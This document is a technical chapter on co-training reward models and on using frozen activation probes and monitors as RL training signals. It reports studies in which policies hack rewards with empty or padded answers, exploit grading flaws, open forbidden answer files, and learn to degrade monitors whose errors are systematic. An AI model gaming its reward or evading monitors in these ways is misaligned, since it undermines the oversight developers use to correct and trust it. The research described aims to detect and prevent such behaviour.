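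A process reward model scores the steps of a solution instead of only the finished answer. This gives the policy more detailed guidance but also more ways to exploit the reward. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with only a conventional process reward learned to write empty or nonsensical responses, which scored highly. The researchers then trained a different process reward model on the same data with new labels. The empty responses disappeared, but the policy hacked the new reward by putting its whole solution into one long step.

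Labels for individual steps are expensive, so updating such a model during training used to be impractical. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, get around this with a method called PRIME, which needs only a verdict on the final answer. Its reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for each token compares the probability that this model gives the token with the probability under a fixed reference model:

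$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad r_\phi(y) = \sum_t r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before that token and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole response, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the reward model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.4. The token rewards are then $0.69\beta$, $0$ and $-1.39\beta$, so the response scores $-0.69\beta$, and only the last token has a negative reward.

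At each iteration the policy writes several responses to each problem, and a verifier checks the final answers. The reward model trains to give correct responses high total scores and wrong ones low scores, using the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[v\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big) + (1-v)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)\Big]$$

where $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy then trains on the token rewards together with the verifier's verdict.

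Cui and colleagues compared process reward models that they updated online with one that they froze after offline training. An online model that started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, with no separate reward training, performed best. They conclude that updating the process reward model online is key to PRIME's success. The conclusion fits the evidence, but the online model also received a verified label for each of the policy's new responses, and the offline model did not. Much like the Cooper experiment, this one therefore compares having fresh, reliable labels with having no fresh labels.

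PRIME shows that an updated reward model can help even when a verifier is available. Compared with training on the verifier's verdicts alone, it reached the same performance with 2.5 times fewer samples and improved the final results on mathematics by 6.9%. The token rewards presumably helped the policy identify which parts of a solution mattered. The method only works for tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out, so it does not directly apply to preferences about summaries or advice.

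### Keeping co-training stable

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) update the reward model most often of all, three times for every policy update. Their method, R-AIRL, applies adversarial imitation learning to written reasoning, so the policy's reward again comes from a discriminator.

They include several measures to keep the two networks from destabilising each other:

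- The discriminator trains for 250 steps before the policy starts learning, so the policy's first rewards are not random.
- The extra discriminator updates let it keep up with changes in the policy. With only one update per policy step, they say, the reward is noisy and easier to hack.
- A replay buffer stores the 50 most recent batches of good and bad solutions, and the discriminator trains on samples from the buffer, so each update covers more than the policy's latest outputs.
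- Clipping limits how high or low the reward for a token can go.

The paper tests clipping on its own. In six experiments with different limits, the trained policies solved between 52% and 58% of the problems in GSM8K, and the version with no limit tied for the best result. The replay buffer and the extra updates stayed in place in every experiment, so this test does not measure their contribution.

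The labels mattered far more. In ordinary adversarial imitation, the discriminator only has to separate the expert's solutions from the policy's, so it can succeed by recognising the expert's style. With these labels, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 31% of the problems. Accuracy rose to 56% when the researchers counted a policy's solution as good if its final answer agreed with the expert's. They also added bad examples by putting errors into expert solutions while keeping the expert's style. Across these changes, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and its correlation with correct formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

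Fanconi and colleagues say the method uses no external verifier. But for problems with a single right answer, comparing an answer with an expert's amounts to checking it against an answer key. Policies they trained directly on a verifier did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though often by only a few points.

Detailed rewards were also hard to train on. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 85.8% of problems when the discriminator scored only the end of each solution, and 38.4% when it scored every token. The model had solved 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's solutions. In the unstable runs, the learned reward could rise without lasting improvement in accuracy, so frequent updates did not prevent a gap between the two. Fanconi and colleagues blame the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier.

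Even in the failed run, the finished reward model could still tell better solutions from worse ones. Using it to choose the best of 16 solutions from the policy it had trained raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. A reward can apparently be good enough to choose among a small number of solutions and still be a poor training signal. Fanconi and colleagues do not compare R-AIRL with a frozen discriminator, so their results show how to keep a reward stable while updating it, but not whether updating it was better than freezing it.

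### Labels, memory and speed

Updating the reward model requires labels that the policy cannot corrupt. The gold model, the answer checker and the verifier in these experiments all labeled responses independently of the policy and the reward model. When the labels came from the reward model itself, as in the variant of R2M that updated only the scoring head, the results were mixed at best. RLP-SPG, which uses synthetic labels, did worse than a frozen reward in most settings.

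The policy can influence even an independent checker's verdicts. About 4% of the responses that Cooper's checker accepted were wrong. If the policy wrote more responses like these, they would enter the reward model's training data as correct examples. Human labellers are easier to mislead, as in the earlier example of confident wrong answers.

An updated reward model is most useful when trusted labels are scarce, as human comparisons are. Wolf and colleagues needed only 1,000 new labels per round because the reward model supplied all the other scores. If trusted labels are available for every response, the policy can train on them instead. In that setting, Cooper barely improved on its checker and R-AIRL did worse than a verifier, although PRIME gained from its more detailed rewards.

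Updates to the reward model also have to preserve its fixes for old exploits, because the policy may still be able to use them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied a policy that had learned to exploit its reward in three ways. Blocking two of them concentrated the hacking on the third. Switching to a gold reward largely stopped the hacking, but direct tests could still elicit the underlying ability, and hacking returned quickly once the flawed reward was restored. If an update undoes the fix for an old exploit, the policy may soon start using that exploit again.

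Pooling all earlier comparisons is the simplest form of memory, but retraining takes more compute every round. R-AIRL's buffer takes less compute, but it holds only 50 batches in a run of 400 adversarial steps. Cooper and PRIME train their reward models only on the current batch, so they have no stored examples to prevent forgetting. Cooper's reward model had stable accuracy on a fixed test, which suggests that it kept its general ability, but the test did not include the policy's old exploits.

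Finally, the developer has to update the reward model before an exploit takes over. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of the policy's responses contain an apology and each policy update multiplies the odds of an apology by 1.1. The developer then collects 1,000 comparisons of random pairs. A comparison shows most directly whether apologies are good when only one of the two responses contains an apology.

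| Policy updates before the comparisons | Responses with an apology | Pairs in which only one response has an apology |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 31 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 50 |
| 25 | 9.9% | 178 |
| 50 | 54% | 496 |
| 100 | 99% | 14 |

After 5 updates there are few examples to learn from, but the exploit has done little damage. After 100 updates nearly every response contains an apology, so the comparisons again provide little evidence about whether apologies help. Older comparisons are useful then because they include responses without the exploit.

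The best interval depends on how fast the policy is changing, how many labels the developer can afford and how long the rest of the system takes to adjust. Less frequent corrections worked better in the off-policy experiments described earlier. Hong and colleagues did not test slower schedules, so it is unknown whether a single update before step 120 would have kept their frozen run from collapsing. If an update comes too late, the developer may also have to restore an earlier copy of the policy, because in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues a better reward model did not repair a policy that had already overoptimised.

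## Frozen monitors and probes used as training signals

A developer who wants to discourage false claims or harmful answers may be able to use a small activation probe instead of another full reward model, because a language model that processes a response already computes much of the relevant information. Each score then depends on both the probe and the language model whose activations it takes as input, and the developer can freeze either one without the other.

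### A frozen probe on a changing network

Let $h_\theta(x,y)$ be the activations that the current policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces when it processes prompt $x$ and response $y$. Let $h_0(x,y)$ be the activations that a frozen copy of the starting model produces for the same text. A frozen probe $f$ can supply either of two rewards:

$$f\big(h_\theta(x,y)\big) \qquad\qquad f\big(h_0(x,y)\big)$$

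A frozen probe can be applied to the activations of the policy being trained or to those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Its score is a fixed function of the text only if it uses the frozen copy. Suppose the probe adds one activation to twice another. For a certain response, the starting model's activations are 0.2 and 0.4, so the score is 1.0. After some training, the policy's activations for the same response are 0.3 and −0.1, so the score falls to 0.1, even though neither the probe nor the response has changed. With the frozen copy, the score would still be 1.0.

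| | Activations from a frozen model | Activations from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | The same text always gets the same score | The score can change whenever the policy does |
| Refitted probe | The score changes only when the developer refits the probe | The score changes for both reasons |

The choice also affects what training can do to lower a penalty, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). If the penalty is the probe's score on the policy's own activations, the gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

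$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(h_\theta(x,y))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(h_\theta(x,y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(h_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

Following the first part makes high-scoring responses less likely. Following the second changes a response's activations, and therefore its score, without changing its text. With a frozen copy, the second part is zero because $h_0$ does not depend on $\theta$.

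A developer who reads the current policy can leave the second part out of the update, which engineers call detaching the score. This removes the direct pressure on the activations, but they still change as the policy trains, so the score of a given text can drift.

### Scoring the policy's text with a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. The method is called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

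1. The starting model writes long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the checkable claims and uses web search to label each one as supported or not.
2. Two probes learn from these labels. One locates claims in a text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy receives a separate prompt. It decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response that does so.
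4. Gemini grades examples of these responses. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, learn to predict the grades from the starting model's activations.
5. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a retraction or correction, a frozen copy of the starting model processes the same text, and the matching probe turns the copy's activations into a score. The update changes only the policy.

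The method multiplies the probe's score by two ratings from the starting model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. A correction that the probe scores highly therefore earns very little reward if it is unreadable. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, the method also adds a term that steers the policy towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They also argue that a probe is less able than a full reward model to learn false patterns from limited data, because it is a very simple network that uses features the language model already has.

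The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the starting model, but only 10 points of that reduction came from changes in what the policy writes without help. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting them while the policy was still writing the answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the reward probes to choose one. Without reinforcement learning, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the starting model's false claims by roughly 30%.

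Prasad and colleagues found little sign of reward hacking. The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the starting model, so it had not lowered its error count by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Corrections selected using the reward probes were also equally good when the probes ran on the trained policy's activations instead of the frozen copy's, though the researchers tested this on only one run.

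Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results, so these checks would miss any errors it passed on to the probes. The researchers did audit labels by hand. They say the policy might learn to exploit the probes if training continued longer.

### Using the score as a filter

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a frozen copy of the starting model to reduce padding in written reasoning. Language models often keep reasoning after they could already give the right answer. To find that point, the researchers cut off the reasoning after each step and make the model answer immediately. They label every step after the first correct answer as padding. They train a probe to predict these labels from the starting model's activations, then keep both the probe and that copy of the model fixed. Parekh and Goyal say this gives the policy "a stable scoring boundary". RLFR's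 reward probes also read a frozen model during training, although Parekh and Goyal present this as a difference between the two methods.

The task reward comes from an exact check of the answer, and the probe only decides which responses count. Let $r$ be the result of the check, $\bar p$ the probe's average score over the steps of a response, and $\tau$ a threshold. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar p < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

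The method, ProFIL, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Finally, it sets the advantage of every filtered response to zero. The table shows the effect on an invented group of four responses, with $\tau$ at 0.5.

| Response | Check | Probe's score | Advantage without the filter | Advantage with the filter |
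|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1 | 0.1 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Correct, slightly padded | 1 | 0.3 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Correct, heavily padded | 1 | 0.8 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.2 | −1.73 | −1.00 |

Training no longer reinforces the heavily padded response, but it does not push the policy away from it either. The other correct responses gain more than before because the filtered response counts as zero in the group's average.

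Parekh and Goyal tested the filter on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the amount of padding, as measured by the frozen probe, and the accuracy of the final policy.

| Task | Padding, ordinary training | Padding, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
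| Choosing software tools (ToolUse) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The paper describes these results as reductions of 11% to 100%, but on two of the tasks there was almost nothing to remove. The 100% reduction in school mathematics was three responses out of 500, and the reduction on ToolUse is small enough to be chance. Only the programming result is substantial. Accuracy on that task fell slightly by the end of training, although the best accuracy during training was higher with the filter (37% against 30%, measured on sampled responses).

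The researchers also had GPT-4.1, which never saw the probe's scores, rate the programming responses. It rated 73% as free of padding with ProFIL and 49% without, which is good evidence that the policy changed its writing rather than merely learning to satisfy the probe. But when a judge compared pairs of programming responses, it found the ordinary policy's response more padded only 57% of the time, which suggests a smaller effect.

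The researchers also checked whether the probe could still recognise padding after training. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen padded response above a randomly chosen unpadded one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe's AUROC on programming responses was 1.000 before, during and after training. The same probe had reached only 0.928 on held-out data when it was first trained, so the later test may have used clearer examples. Each version of the policy was also trained only once.

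### Replacing an expensive test

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), Wolf, Watts and colleagues train a policy to write practice tasks for another language model, the solver. A task is useful if the solver sometimes gets it right, which for mathematics and programming they define as succeeding in one, two or three of eight attempts. Measuring the solver's success rate during training would be very slow, because a single attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes.

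PROPEL runs the solver on one large batch of tasks before training. A probe learns to predict which tasks are useful, using the activations of a frozen copy of the task writer. During training, a task that fails a basic validity check gets a fixed penalty, and a valid one gets the probe's score.

The evaluation used the solver's real attempts, not the probe's score. For programming puzzles, the share of useful tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0% with a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% with a 7-billion-parameter solver. For software bugs in projects that neither the probe nor the policy had seen in training, it rose from 9.8% to 19.6% in a single run.

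Even with the reward frozen, policies trained on a single probe concentrated on one topic, presumably because the probe scored tasks on that topic highly. The team reduced this by training several probes and using the lowest of their scores, a pessimistic rule that others have also applied to reward models. The rate of useful tasks was still 86% higher than before training.

A frozen reward may also stop being useful sooner here than in most other settings, because the probe predicts which tasks are difficult for one particular solver. If that solver trains on the new tasks and improves, some of them become too easy, but the probe will still reward similar tasks.

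### Does the language model have to be frozen?

None of these three projects compared its policy with a matching one trained on a probe that read the policy's own changing activations. Fel and colleagues did. In one of their experiments, Qwen3.5-9B solved number puzzles under a prompt that told it not to open a file containing the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe-like score for prohibited behaviour nearly eliminated this, whether the score used activations from the current policy or from a frozen model. The policies then solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

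The researchers also gave these policies chess puzzles, which they had not trained on. The policy trained with the frozen model solved 71% of them honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for policies scored on their own activations. The frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, is much larger than the policy, and its size may account for the advantage, which weakens the evidence for freezing.

The harmlessness experiments are a cleaner test, because the frozen model was a copy of the starting policy. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had lost most of its tendency to refuse requests. Two of the rewards measured how far an answer's activations lay along the direction from the average safe answer to the average harmful one. One took the activations from the current policy, with the score detached, and recalculated the direction after every update. The other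 took them from the frozen copy. Fel and colleagues compared these rewards with an earlier method that trains through a probe on the policy's own activations, so both parts of the gradient apply.

The table gives results for prompts that the researchers did not use when choosing which copy of each policy to keep. An automatic judge rated harmfulness from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well a probe fitted before training still detected harmful answers from the trained policy's activations.

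| Reward | Harmfulness (Mistral, Llama) | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73, 0.72 | 91%, 89% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Probe on the current policy, score not detached | 0.21, 0.30 | 91%, 86% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Direction from the current policy, score detached | 0.01, 0.02 | 72%, 73% | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Direction from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 67%, 81% | 0.84, 0.85 |

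The last two rows are very similar, so freezing the language model made little difference in these fairly short runs. Training directly through the original probe's score damaged the probe. When Fel and colleagues instead used the earlier method's probe as a detached reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. In the number puzzles, the original probe's accuracy also fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through the score, but stayed at 87% to 90% in the other versions. A newly fitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every version, so the policy's activations still contained the information.

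Detaching the score may therefore be enough for a short run, and it avoids running a second model. But the harmlessness results come from one run per setting, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from freezing.

### When the text itself becomes the exploit

Fel and colleagues continued some of the harmlessness runs for much longer. After 400 updates through the probe's score, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. With the frozen copy, the norm of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of the starting model's, and the original probe worked almost as well as in a run with no penalty for harm. Mistral's final layers changed more.

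Even so, the answers deteriorated with extended training on the frozen copy's scores. The policies wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. These scores were not necessarily wrong, since a page of refusals is harmless. But the reward measured only harmfulness, and the KL penalty did not prevent the deterioration.

The exploit was in the text, so a developer who inspected only Llama's activations would have found them close to normal while the answers became useless. Even in the shorter runs, policies trained on the frozen copy's scores refused more safe requests than they had before training.

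### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

A frozen monitor that is accurate on a test set can still fail in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B in three environments. In the first, the policy solves programming problems with a flaw in the grading. In the second, it answers medical questions and gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the third, it writes short biographies and can gain more reward from extra detail than it loses through inaccuracy. The researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

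Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor, activation probes and language models that judge the response. In the basic version, a response lost reward if the monitor flagged it. The monitors stayed fixed during training, but the probes read the current policy's activations. Wong and colleagues consider this setup the most realistic for large training runs. The policies learned to lower the monitors' accuracy, and most of the programming runs with a basic monitor still ended in reward hacking.

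A monitor's accuracy before training did not predict whether it would work. Four language models did about equally well as judges on a fixed set of programming responses, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Policies monitored by GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of the test problems. Those monitored by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, barely more than before training.

Wong and colleagues also tested the other three judges on responses from policies trained against Qwen3 235B. Qwen's accuracy had dropped by 43%. The other judges' accuracy dropped by 30% to 34%, even though the policies had never trained against them, so the judges evidently share many weaknesses.

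In their work on PROPEL, Wolf and colleagues note that a probe can classify a test set well and still give nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. Before choosing a probe, they therefore measure how much its reward varies across the starting policy's outputs, as well as its accuracy.

### Random and repeatable errors

To test how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors for the programming environment by taking the correct label for each response and reversing a random share of them, which gave accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% monitors matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both at preventing reward hacking and at preserving the policy's performance.

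Two monitors that catch the same share of exploits can affect training differently if their errors follow different patterns. Suppose a policy has ten equally common kinds of exploit. Monitor A has a 90% chance of catching any exploit, whatever its kind. Monitor B always catches nine kinds and always misses the tenth. Both catch 90% of exploits before training, but under monitor B the tenth kind earns more reward than the others, so training favours it. The table assumes that each update multiplies the odds of the tenth kind, relative to the other nine, by 1.1.

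| Policy updates | Exploits caught by A (random errors) | Exploits caught by B (repeatable errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 25 | 90% | 45% |
| 50 | 90% | 7% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% |

Monitor A also misses some exploits, and training reinforces the ones it misses. But the next exploit of the same kind still has a 90% chance of being caught, so no kind has a lasting advantage. Random errors make training noisier but give the policy no pattern to learn.

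A fully frozen monitor makes the same error whenever it scores the same response. Such errors are dangerous when a whole class of responses shares them, because the policy can then learn to produce more of that class. An error that affects only one exact response would hardly matter, since a policy rarely writes the same long response twice.

Adding random noise to a real monitor does not solve the problem. If a developer reverses a random 10% of monitor B's verdicts, the monitor catches the first nine kinds 90% of the time and the tenth kind 10% of the time, so the tenth kind still earns the most reward. The artificial monitors worked because they had no systematic errors, and building them required the correct labels, which a developer normally lacks.

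Random errors still weaken the penalty for exploits and punish some honest responses. In the programming environment, a solution earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Wong and colleagues calculate that if the monitor is 90% accurate and 35% of honest attempts succeed, an exploit earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Their figures match a penalty of 3 points for each flagged response. The table extends the calculation to lower accuracies.

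| Accuracy of the monitor | Average reward for an exploit | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 82.5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

When a monitor's accuracy is below about 82.5%, exploits earn more reward than honest work, even though the policy cannot learn the monitor's errors. The 70% monitor was therefore a weak deterrent. It could still match real monitors of higher accuracy, which shows how much effectiveness those monitors had lost during training.

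The break-even point also depends on how hard the task is. If half of the honest attempts succeeded, a monitor with random errors would need only 75% accuracy. Without a monitor, every run learned the exploit on the original programming problems, but only 60% did when Wong and colleagues replaced some of the problems with easier ones.

They then tried to improve the monitors in the other two environments. They lowered the threshold for flagging a response, used easier problems, replaced the judge with a more capable one, and discarded responses that the probe flagged instead of penalising them, much as ProFIL does. In the medical environment, both kinds of monitor then reduced reward hacking to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. For biographies, the improved judge lowered the rate of reward hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe lowered it by only 9.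 That probe had detected 68% of the false content in its training data, but only about 30% of the false content the policy produced as reward hacking increased.
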